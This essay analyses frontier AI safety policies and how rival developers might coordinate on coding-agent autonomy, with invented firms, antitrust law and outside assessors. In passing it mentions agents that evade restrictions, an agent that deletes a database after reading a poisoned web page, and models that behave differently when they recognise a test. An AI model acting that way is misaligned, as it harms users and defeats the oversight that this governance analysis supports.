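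Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has been at version 3.1 since 17 April, and that was still the newest version on its web page in July. When the company decides whether a public release poses an acceptable risk of misuse, it can consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If similarly capable models have few safeguards, it reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. It can also judge its protection against model theft adequate if, for example, that protection matches the security of similar models elsewhere.

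Google DeepMind doesn't list rivals' models as a consideration when it judges safeguards against misalignment or automated research risks. These risks are the closest to product autonomy because they come from a system's own actions. Leaving rivals out makes sense here, since one company's badly behaved agent does not make another's any safer. Google DeepMind still makes all these judgements itself, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

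Clauses that let a company loosen its commitments can also become easier to use over time. Anthropic's original 2023 policy allowed it to relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was heading for imminent global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version extended this permission to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

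### The marginal risk argument

These clauses rely on the marginal risk argument, which holds that a developer's system adds little risk because rivals' systems already pose it. The best case for it is that restraint can sometimes increase harm. Suppose a company forbids its coding agent to merge changes automatically. The harm to outsiders that this prevents is

H(1 − sr),

where H is the harm those merges would have caused, s is the share of them that customers go on making with a rival's agent, and r is the harm from a rival's merge relative to the company's own. The earlier example, in which H was $900,000 a year and s was 40%, assumed an equally harmful rival, so the cap prevented $540,000 of harm. If the rival's agent is twice as harmful, the cap prevents only $180,000, and if it is three times as harmful, the cap *adds* $180,000. A company that knew this and kept the cap anyway would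 be protecting its own record at the public's expense.

The argument works better for weapons misuse than for accidents. Somebody who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it, so a second such model adds relatively little danger. But accidents add up, because every automatic merge has some chance of wrecking a database. For a coding agent, the argument therefore depends on how many merges would move to a rival and how careful that rival is. The company usually has poor estimates of both.

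The most serious objection is that every developer can make the argument at the same time. If three developers sell identical agents, each may calculate that withdrawing automatic merges would only lead its customers to make them with another agent. All three may be correct, so none of them withdraws the feature and all the harm continues. The error is to treat the rivals' behaviour as fixed, when they may be selling automatic merges partly because the others do. Anthropic defines the argument in terms of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but a risk is avoidable if rivals would all stop posing it together.

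The argument can therefore be right about what one company achieves alone and still be a bad reason for the industry to carry on. Anthropic has two rules that make this harder to overlook. It must acknowledge significant absolute risks from its models even when they add little to the total. And if it considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because of rivals, it must publish:

- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards
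- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

A company with a coding agent could adopt a simpler version, in which its reviewers write down the agent's total expected harm before they see a comparison with rivals.

### How three developers can lower one another's standards

In another invented example, Ash, Birch and Cedar sell coding agents. Before an agent's changes reach live software, people read 90% of them at Ash, 70% at Birch and 50% at Cedar. Each company has promised to keep its share unless a rival reads less. It may then lower its share, but must stay at least five percentage points above the rival that reads the least. This resembles OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the other developer.

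| Share of changes that people read (Ash / Birch / Cedar) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each company knows its rivals' true shares | 90 / 70 / 50 | 55 / 55 / 50 | 55 / 55 / 50 | 55 / 55 / 50 |
| Each company underestimates its rivals by ten points | 90 / 70 / 50 | 45 / 45 / 50 | 40 / 40 / 40 | 35 / 35 / 35 |

With accurate information, the average falls from 70% to about 53% without anyone breaking a promise. It stops there because Cedar has no rival below it. But companies may underestimate each other, for instance because they hear about rivals' accidents but can't see rivals' internal checks. Once the three companies are level, an error of ten points against a margin of five lowers every company's share by five points a round, until nobody reads anything. From the end of round 1, each company believes it is the most careful of the three.

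A margin larger than the error would prevent the spiral, but Ash and Birch would still fall most of the way to Cedar's level. OpenAI requires rigorous confirmation, which should keep the error small, but it doesn't state how large its margin has to be. Google DeepMind's example of matching other developers' security has no margin. A fixed minimum is more reliable. If each company had promised to read at least 40% whatever its rivals did, the fall would stop at that level.

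Clauses that can only tighten a commitment can't cause this decline. If each company instead promised to raise its share to that of the less careful of its two rivals, Cedar would rise to 70% and the others would stay where they were.

### Promises that start together

However, clauses that tighten may never take effect. If each of three companies promises to adopt a cap after the other two have, none of them has to go first. Anthropic's second scenario would have this problem if every developer copied it, since each could wait for the rest to develop strong safety measures. Karnofsky is more optimistic. He expects that if Anthropic achieved strong assurance against misalignment, it would say so publicly and offer private evidence where necessary. He thinks such commitments would do a lot to prevent a race to the bottom if all the relevant companies behaved this way.

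An assurance contract removes the need for anyone to go first. Each party signs a promise that becomes binding only once enough others have signed. Many treaties work this way, taking effect only after a set number of countries have ratified them.

Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar draw up a contract that requires people to read at least 80% of each company's changes and takes effect once all three have signed. Until then, each company keeps its own standard. Afterwards, Birch and Cedar must raise theirs to 80%, while Ash can stay at 90%. The rivals' conduct determines whether the 80% rule applies, but the figure is fixed, so mistaken beliefs about rivals can't lower the standard step by step. If the contract collapses, each company returns to its earlier promise, not to the level of the least careful rival.

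The same arrangement would work for a full cap on automatic merges. If each company has the costs and gains from the earlier estimate, a company that signs loses nothing while a rival refuses, because the cap doesn't apply until all three sign. If the other two have already signed, it gains $800,000 a year by signing. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, at least for a company that would benefit from a shared cap.

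Requiring every company to sign gives each one a veto. If two signatures are enough, the third company can stay out and sell automatic merges to the others' customers. If 3% of each signer's customers leave, the signers still gain $200,000 each, but above 4% they lose money. The contract alone also doesn't stop cheating after it takes effect. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company that secretly restores the feature still gains, so the contract needs a way to detect this and either a penalty or a right to withdraw.

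### Two clauses for the coding agent

The invented company could add these clauses to its charter. "Major rivals" means the three competitors with the most customers for comparable agents.

| | Conditional cap | Conditional sunset clause |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimum that never depends on rivals** | A person reads every change to code that handles payments, logins or personal data before the merge. | All permissions expire on 31 January and 31 July. |
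| **Extra promise** | A person reads every change before it reaches live software. | Permissions to change live software or visit websites also expire on 30 April and 31 October. |
| **Trigger** | Two major rivals have signed the same promise. It takes effect for all signers 60 days later. | Two major rivals have signed a promise that equivalent permissions expire every three months. |
| **Evidence** | Signed public promises, product documentation, and monthly attempts from ordinary paid accounts to make each rival's agent merge a change by itself. | Signed public promises, and after each renewal a public note of what the signer tested and what it refused or restricted. |
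| **Who judges** | The board's risk committee, advised by the head of risk. The product head can submit evidence but has no vote. | The same. |
| **If the evidence is unclear** | The cap doesn't start. If it already applies, it stays. | The extra dates don't start. If they already apply, they stay. |
| **How it ends** | The committee confirms that a signer has restored automatic merges and not withdrawn them within 30 days. The company gives 90 days' notice, and its agent must pass a new comparison with the reference version. | A signer publishes no renewal note twice in a row. The extra dates end after the next one. |

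The triggers depend on signatures, so all the signers can start on the same day. The risk committee decides whether a rival has cheated, because the product head would benefit from finding that it had. The comparison with the reference version stops the company from treating a rival's bad behaviour as proof that its own agent is safe.

The company has to be able to afford the minimum even if rivals don't match it, so it should separately estimate what share of customers it could lose because of the minimum and still break even. Two additional renewals a year would cost about $200,000 if each costs as much as the July renewal. The minimum should also be useful on its own. If it only required the agent to keep a log, the policy would look strict but might never restrict anything.

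The sunset clause is the weaker of the two because compliance is harder to check. A paying customer can check whether an agent merges code by itself, but may be unable to tell from a renewal note whether the signer made a careful decision or just completed a formality. A signer that never refuses or restricts anything for two years deserves closer questions, though its agent may simply be safe.

### What one company can see of another

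Both clauses depend on the company being able to find out what its rivals do. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to determine whether one of its scenarios applies. Karnofsky adds that it is very hard to know competitors' safeguards, and to a large extent even their models' capabilities, especially when the models are in training or used only internally.

A coding agent's published defaults are easier to see. Anthropic announced when auto mode became the default, and any competitor could have bought a subscription to test it. But an outsider can't see the exact threshold at which an automated check blocks an action, the permissions in private contracts with large customers, or what a rival's engineers let the agent do inside the company.

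Test accounts can detect only some of a rival's secret changes. Suppose a rival secretly lifts the cap for 5% of its customers, chosen at random. Twenty test accounts would have a 64% chance of including at least one with the cap lifted, and sixty would have a 95% chance. If the rival lifts the cap only in private contracts with large businesses, no number of ordinary accounts will reveal it.

This uncertainty affects the two kinds of clause in opposite ways. OpenAI has to confirm a rival's carelessness before it can use its loosening clause, so its safeguards stay in place if it can't see what the rival is doing. Anthropic needs clear or strong evidence before its stricter commitments apply, so those commitments don't take effect if it can't see what rivals are doing. A high standard of proof therefore protects the public in the first case but leaves it with the weaker commitments in the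 second.

Anthropic could reverse its default and promise to pause unless it had evidence about its rivals. Karnofsky rejects this because it could commit the company to a large sacrifice that nobody thinks is a good idea. His objection, like the collective action argument, is much weaker against a cap on one product feature. The drafted cap takes a middle position because it requires evidence both to take effect and to be lifted.

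Companies that want the triggers to work can make themselves easier to observe. They could give an embedded evaluator, meaning an outside assessor, continuing access like an employee's, so that the evaluator can confirm a setting without revealing it to competitors. Without such access, a company should make its promises conditional only on settings that a paying customer can test, and should include its rules for agents used inside the company in the minimum.

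## Agreeing on reviews with rivals within competition law

The conditional cap drafted for the coding agent takes effect once two rivals have signed the same promise. That makes it an agreement between competitors, and competition law (antitrust law in the US) restricts such agreements even when they would make products safer. Ash, Birch and Cedar could probably share a list of past accidents with little legal risk, but their customers might sue them if they signed the cap on automatic merges.

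### Six things developers could agree on

The least binding agreement would be to keep records in a common format. Each company would list every increase in its agent's autonomy, with the date it was approved and the safeguard the approval relied on, and no company would have to change its product. If the companies also agreed on a review method, they would run the same comparison tests against their own reference versions. Sharing incident reports would be a bigger commitment, because a company would have to tell its rivals when its agent had wrecked a database or got around a restriction.

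Common triggers would require all three companies to hold a review at certain moments, such as before any increment that removes a human check. Each company would still decide how to respond to the result. A common cap would remove that choice, since no agent could merge code that a person had not read. Common expiry dates would have the broadest effect, because every permission at every company, including harmless ones that no cap would affect, would lapse on the same day unless somebody renewed it.

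### How US law judges an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

A plaintiff first has to show that an agreement exists. A company that caps its own agent after noticing a rival's cap has acted alone, so section 1 does not apply. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors, with nothing more to suggest an agreement, is not enough to bring a case. The assurance contract from the previous section is a signed agreement, so it does not have this protection.

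The court then applies one of two tests. It treats some agreements as illegal *per se*, without examining their effects. These include price-fixing, bid-rigging, dividing up customers and bare limits on output. The court judges most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show harm to competition, the defendants can answer with a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit.

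A joint promise to slow AI development is legally risky because a court could see it as a limit on output. The law firm Holland & Knight defines such limits broadly enough to include the quality and pace of production as well as the quantity. Training slides by another law firm, Crowell & Moring (2025), list limits on availability and restrictions on innovation among agreements not to compete. A cap on automatic merges fits this description fairly well, because customers get an agent that does less. The companies could reply that they still compete on price and code quality and sell as many subscriptions as they like, which might persuade a court to use the rule of reason. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view companies much more favorably if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable.

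Good motives are only a limited defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that defendants cannot justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Ash, Birch and Cedar would have to show that their cap *helps* competition, perhaps because buyers who fear accidents would otherwise avoid coding agents. In the earlier estimate, the best reason for the cap was that it prevents harm to outsiders, but that would probably count for little in court.

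Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses. Suppose a court found that the shared cap cost each of the company's 2,000 customers $500 a year. They would lose $1 million a year, and the damages would be $3 million. The cap earns the company $800,000 a year, so if its chance of losing the case is above about 27%, the expected damages exceed the gain, even before legal fees. Each defendant can also be liable for the whole group's damages, which would be $9 million if the company's two rivals had the same number of customers and couldn't pay.

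### What the research act protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives two advantages to companies that jointly research, test, produce or exchange research information. Courts must judge the joint work under the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. A project by Ash, Birch and Cedar to build comparison tests for coding agents would probably qualify.

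The Act does not cover agreements that restrict how the partners market or provide their own separate products, and it mostly excludes limits on their other research. It also excludes exchanges of price, cost or marketing information that the project does not need. The common cap almost certainly doesn't qualify, because it restricts what each company sells. If it did, damages would fall to $1 million and the company could accept an 80% chance of losing. Holland & Knight describe the existing protection for pacing agreements as only partial.

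Companies have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. American Action Forum, a policy institute, says the withdrawal left businesses uncertain. The agencies have since asked for views on a replacement. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from a technology think tank, recommend restoring two of the old thresholds. One covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, and the other covered joint research that faced at least three independent rival efforts with the means and motive to do similar work. Three coding-agent companies with 6% of the market each would have met the 20% threshold, but a group of the largest frontier developers might not. Neither threshold protected agreements that were illegal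 *per se*.

### Ranking the six agreements by risk

The ranking below runs from lowest risk to highest. It is a judgement, since no US court appears to have ruled on an agreement of this kind.

| Agreement | Legal risk | Main reason | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common record | Low | A shared format leaves every product decision to each company | Showing rivals increments that have not launched yet |
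| Shared incident reports | Low | The agencies have accepted similar sharing about cyber threats | Including customers' names, costs or product plans |
| Common review method | Low to moderate | Joint testing gets the rule of reason and can qualify under the research act | Designing tests that a rival's product is bound to fail |
| Common triggers | Moderate | Each company decides on the result, but reviews affect when features launch | A fixed waiting period before launch |
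| Common expiry dates | High | The companies agree when features stop being available | Agreeing which permissions to renew |
| Common cap | Highest | The companies agree not to sell something that customers want | Penalties for members, or pressure on companies outside |

The support for incident reports comes from a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement concerned technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures. It may not cover discussions between AI companies about capabilities, deployment conditions or release dates, which are closer to decisions about what to sell. A report that an agent deleted a database after reading a poisoned web page resembles a cyber threat warning, but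 a note that the company will therefore delay website access until March goes further because it discloses release plans.

Expiry dates are less risky than a cap because each company can renew every permission, and customers lose nothing if all three do so on time. But the dates act as a cap if the companies also agree on what a permission must achieve to be renewed, and the arrangement is worse than a cap if the product heads meet beforehand to compare plans.

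This is a problem for re-baselining, where companies have a commercial reason to settle the consequences of failure before they run the tests. An agreement that a failing company must withdraw automatic merges is nearly as risky legally as a common cap. It is safer for companies to agree only on the test and for each to publish its own rule for failure. Rivals can then see whether a company keeps its rule, but can't force it to.

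Companies that want more certainty can describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the agreement. Ash, Birch and Cedar would benefit most from asking about common triggers. Even a favourable letter would not stop customers from suing. Mondaq notes that courts in private cases may find agency guidance persuasive but need not follow it. It advises companies to define the collaboration narrowly and keep making their own decisions.

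### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. The ban expressly covers agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", so a joint limit on AI autonomy is at least as open to legal challenge in the EU as in the United States. An agreement can be exempt if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in place.

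Safety may count for more under these conditions than under US law, because a safer agent is arguably a better product. The companies would still struggle to show that a common cap was necessary if a common test would also have reduced accidents. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million for colluding with Daimler on the technical development of exhaust-cleaning systems. The carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, whereas a safety cap would aim to reduce harm. But the case shows that the Commission will treat collusion over a technical feature as a cartel even when nobody fixes a price.

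### From a staff petition to a lawsuit

In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research, but didn't call for a pause. Their main argument is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that no tools for slowing down together exist yet.

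Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Their colleagues' comments show that the signatures settle little. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wants developers to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government steps in. That would expose them to more antitrust risk than the statement does. US courts protect competitors who jointly petition the government, even for rules that would hurt other companies, but the protection does not extend to private agreements on the same rules.

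In September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Holland & Knight, he proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination between developers in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with other governments. Developers could jointly set checkpoints, where a model that showed a specified dangerous capability would have to pass agreed alignment tests before further development or release. They could also agree to limit the computing power used in training, the design of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk supported the call the same day.

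A checkpoint for a coding agent would combine a common trigger with a conditional cap. For example, companies would have to test an agent before letting it deploy its own code, and could not release it until it passed. Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination was legally difficult and would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. Mediation alone would be weak protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known about their scheme to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that official approval gave no immunity unless Congress had provided for it.

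Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on 15 September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not believe the talks needed an antitrust waiver. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that the talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety and not a broader agreement to slow development. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that the same three companies were already cooperating in April against Chinese attempts to copy their models, and that the acting antitrust chief would say only that his staff monitored such matters.

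Within days, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The accusation is unproven. Supporting the same essay is not in itself an agreement, but three of the defendants held talks, which at least gave them an opportunity to make one. OpenAI later said it did not know whether rivals had comparable standards. If true, this is evidence against a secret deal, but OpenAI published the statement after the lawsuit had begun.

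The case affects what a cautious legal department will allow, even if the defendants win. They have to pay lawyers either way, and a company that sees rivals in court over an alleged slowdown may hesitate to share even an incident report.

### The Banks–Schiff exemption

Two senators, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff, proposed a narrow exemption that would remove some of this fear. Asianet Newsable reports that it would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, about cyber and biological threats, and about attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. It would not authorise a joint slowdown.

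The exemption would cover only part of what a cumulative autonomy review needs. An agent that evades its restrictions is plausibly a case of lost control, but one that deletes a customer's database because it misread an instruction may not be, and a reviewer would want to know about both. The described categories also don't include agreed triggers, caps or expiry dates.

The proposal's status is uncertain. Bloomberg's source said in September that Congress had folded it into the annual defence bill. Gold (2026) wrote in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured the exemption in that legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), discussing chip exports, describes lawmakers still arguing at the end of November over what to add to the bill. Developers should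 therefore plan without an exemption until one becomes law.

### OpenAI's thresholds

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with proof of sufficient safeguards at each new threshold. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does. OpenAI suggested measuring capability with perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

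The proposal does not say who would enforce the thresholds. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that it also does not specify where the first threshold should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. OpenAI was more specific about enforcement in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested a collective limit on how fast frontier capability may grow each year, backed by an international authority that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment. Amodei's proposals, made on the same day in November 2026 as OpenAI's thresholds proposal, rely on legislation instead.

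Perplexity is a hard measure to base an agreement on. Diario TI reports that Pachocki conceded it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from its internal code. For product autonomy the measure is almost useless, since a developer can turn on automatic merges without changing the model's perplexity. Coding-agent companies would need a measure closer to what users experience, such as the share of changes that nobody reads or the hours an agent works between human checks.

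OpenAI has published its own perplexity over time even though it considers the figures commercially sensitive. It is legally safer for one company to publish its figures than to exchange them privately with rivals, because customers and regulators see the same numbers. Agreeing on a threshold that no developer may cross would be much riskier legally. Developers could reduce that risk by treating the threshold as a voluntary standard that each applies to its own models, but this would give a company little protection against a rival that continues past it.

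### Exemption, existing law or cartel

Supporters of an exemption think the fear of lawsuits prevents useful cooperation. Amodei asked for what he called a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but others in the industry seem to want more. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The September lawsuit supports the claim that the legal risk is real. Only Congress can remove that risk, because the agencies cannot stop private plaintiffs from suing.

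Many antitrust specialists think existing law leaves enough room for joint safety work. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, told The Verge that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the antitrust laws don't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who headed the division in September 2026, was considering updating the cyber guidance to cover AI and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. As of 17 September, none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that there is more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

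Most of the antitrust experts on a panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) likewise opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance, including business review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies should weigh safety against lost competition at all, but still wanted guidance because an agency can amend it more easily than Congress can amend a law.

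Critics suspect that the largest developers want to protect their position. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are seeking barriers to entry. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, who objects to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar doubts among lawmakers.

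The critics have a point even about a modest step like a common review method. The coding agent's review charter costs about $1 million a year, or $500 for each of 2,000 customers. A start-up with 200 customers running the same reviews would pay $5,000 per customer, half of its $10,000 margin on each. Large companies might sincerely support a demanding method that also drives small ones out. They could avoid much of this harm by publishing the tests for free and letting small companies run a shorter set, except for permissions that affect live software.

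Some of the disagreement arises because people are discussing different kinds of agreement. Lehane sees no need for a waiver to discuss safety, and Kanter defends cooperation on safety and security. Amodei's checkpoints and limits on computing power go well beyond that, and Mondaq distinguishes a company that paces its own models from competitors that slow down together. A common record, technical incident reports and a shared test method do not seem to need an exemption, though clearer guidance would make it easier for lawyers to approve them. But there are strong arguments against letting competitors agree to cap a feature that customers want, and if the public needs such a cap, it is hard to see why a private contract should set it.

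### When a member cheats

The risk of antitrust liability also weakens enforcement. The companies face a prisoner's dilemma, so a cap on automatic merges needs a penalty for cheating. But courts do not enforce illegal contracts, so if the cap breaks section 1, Ash and Birch cannot sue Cedar for restoring the feature. Fines between members would also resemble how a cartel disciplines its members. The companies can still reserve a right to leave the agreement, much like the threat in the repeated game, but that deters Cedar only if the others would notice the breach in time.

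A company can cheat on an agreement to share incident reports by withholding its own. Suppose each of the three companies has four serious incidents a year. If all three report, each knows of all twelve. If Cedar hides its own, it still knows of twelve, while Ash and Birch know of only eight. Cedar also avoids some embarrassment and gives plaintiffs less evidence. The others could limit access to companies that contribute, but they can't easily tell a company with no incidents from one that hides them.

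Lehane compared the developers' talks to safety cooperation between airlines. Aviation also partly addresses the problem of unreported incidents by letting American pilots report near misses to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the reports. A similar body for coding agents would still depend on companies to report, but it could keep customers' names and product plans from rivals, reducing both legal risk and embarrassment.

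### Developers outside the agreement

A common cap can fail even if no signatory cheats, because enough customers may move to a company that never signed. In the worked example, 6% of customers leave when every rival sells automatic merges, and the company breaks even on the cap if 4% leave. Suppose the agreement covers a share c of rivals' sales and departures fall in proportion, to 6% × (1 − c). The company then breaks even when the agreement covers one third of rivals' sales. If it covers half, 3% of customers leave and the company gains $200,000 a year.

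Customer departures may not fall in proportion as more companies sign. Customers who badly want automatic merges could all move to the one remaining company that sells them. Then 6% would still leave, and each signer would lose $400,000. A single outsider with a good product could break the agreement.

The signers therefore want as many members as possible, while competition authorities worry more as membership grows. Even on the favourable assumption that departures are proportional, the cap works only if members hold at least a third of the market, well above the 20% in the old guidelines. An agreement small enough not to concern a regulator would probably be too small to keep customers from switching.

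Open membership helps with a common record or test method. If a new company can join on the same terms as the founders, a claim of unfair exclusion is harder to sustain, and the company may want the tests anyway to reassure nervous buyers. It has much less reason to agree to a cap on autonomy if greater autonomy is its main selling point. If the founders responded by pressing cloud providers or customers to avoid the company, that organised boycott could itself be illegal. Some of the competition doesn't involve a seller, because a customer can download an open-weight model, build its own coding agent and leave out every approval prompt.

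## Having outsiders set the standard and check the review

Ash, Birch and Cedar could avoid much of the legal risk of a private agreement if an independent body wrote the standard for cumulative autonomy reviews and each company decided for itself whether to adopt it. Some risk would remain, because joint standards can still break competition law. An outside assessor could check whether a company had followed the standard. Because adoption would be voluntary, the standard would matter only if customers, insurers or the public treated companies that follow it differently from those that don't.

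### How a voluntary standard can bind

A large customer can write the standard into its contract with the developer, along with a right to see the assessor's report and to leave early if the developer skips a review. The customer can then enforce the promise under contract law, even though no statute required the developer to make it. In the worked example, 40 buyers who want assurance bring in a combined margin of $400,000 a year. Even without such a contract, a developer that falsely advertises compliance risks a deception case from the FTC.

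Liability insurers have more reason than customers to care about harm to outsiders, because they pay for some of it. The earlier autonomy cap prevents $900,000 of such harm a year, but it costs the company a net $400,000 when 6% of customers leave. A $400,000 premium discount for adopting the cap would offset that cost. An insurer would offer the discount only if courts would otherwise make the company pay for about 44% of the harm, and only if the insurer had enough past claims to estimate the amount. Some insurers may prefer to exclude the risk altogether, which would leave them no reason to ask about reviews. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced clauses they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

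Most buyers and insurers can't inspect an agent themselves, so they rely on an auditor's certificate. An auditor that certifies anything will eventually lose its reputation, and perhaps its accreditation. But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, and may not rehire a strict one.

Public comparison is a weaker pressure, because a list of developers that let outsiders check their reviews does little harm to a company missing from it unless customers read it. The list could still help in the stag hunt described earlier, because an assessor's published confirmation can make each company more confident that its rival is conducting reviews, without any contact between them.

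### What the assessor has to see

Suppose the coding agent has failed its January comparison, and the company announces that it has withdrawn automatic merges. An assessor can confirm from the company's documents that a review took place, but has to do more than read them to find out whether the review was sound and whether the product changed.

| Evidence | What the assessor should do with it | What a paper check would miss |
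|---|---|---|
| Record of increments | Compare it with the live settings, the release notes and a sample of real sessions | A permission that nobody recorded, or customers who now leave the agent alone for hours |
| Reference version | Run some of the comparison tasks on both versions, and add a few new ones | Tasks that were too easy, or a stored January version that no longer runs as it did |
| Decision | Read the assessment as it stood before management saw it, and interview its authors | Three failed test runs that nobody mentioned before the fourth one passed |
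| Proof that the product changed | Try automatic merges from ordinary accounts, and look up the settings of large customers | A feature that came back on after the visit, or never went off under private contracts |

Occasional visits may miss a feature that the company has turned back on. If the company restored automatic merges for 10% of the year, six unannounced checks on random days would have a 47% chance of detecting it, and twenty-four would have a 92% chance. An assessor who can read the live settings at any time doesn't have to rely on well-timed visits.

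The closest precedent concerns catastrophic risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, has reviewed parts of Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports. For the February 2026 report's section on automated research, METR's evidence included five passages omitted from the public version, the draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Such evidence helps an outsider judge the reasoning behind a decision. But because all of it comes from the company under review, a reviewer of the coding agent would also need the product itself.

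Testing only the finished product also has limits. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Reviewing records of a coding agent's real sessions would partly avoid this last problem.

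A standard must also specify what the assessor publishes. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, assessments increasingly need to disclose the system tested, the tools it could use, the testing methods and resources, and the checks on the results. For a cumulative review, the assessor should also disclose the date and settings of the reference version. Otherwise a company could compare against a recent version and truthfully report that little had changed.

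If an outside check costs $100,000 a year, it makes the charter harder to afford. The company could then lose only 0.75% of its customers after a failed review and still break even, down from 1.25% without the check. Ten new customers would bring in enough to cover the check.

### What existing standards require

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certified company has to repeat its risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. A repeated assessment can cover the whole coding agent, not just its newest permission. But the company sets the interval and decides which changes are significant, and it doesn't have to compare the agent with a fixed earlier version. The certificate covers the company's process, so a certified company could still sell an agent that merges too much code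 by itself.

The US standards agency, NIST, began an initiative on AI agents in February 2026. It mainly covers security, compatibility between agents, and ways to identify an agent and the authority it acts under. Reliable identification would make it easier to check a record of increments against what an agent did. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends periodic review, but the framework is voluntary and does not require anyone to add up an agent's permissions.

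The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, publishes technical reports on testing models and working with outside assessors. The reports focus on severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and members don't have to follow them.

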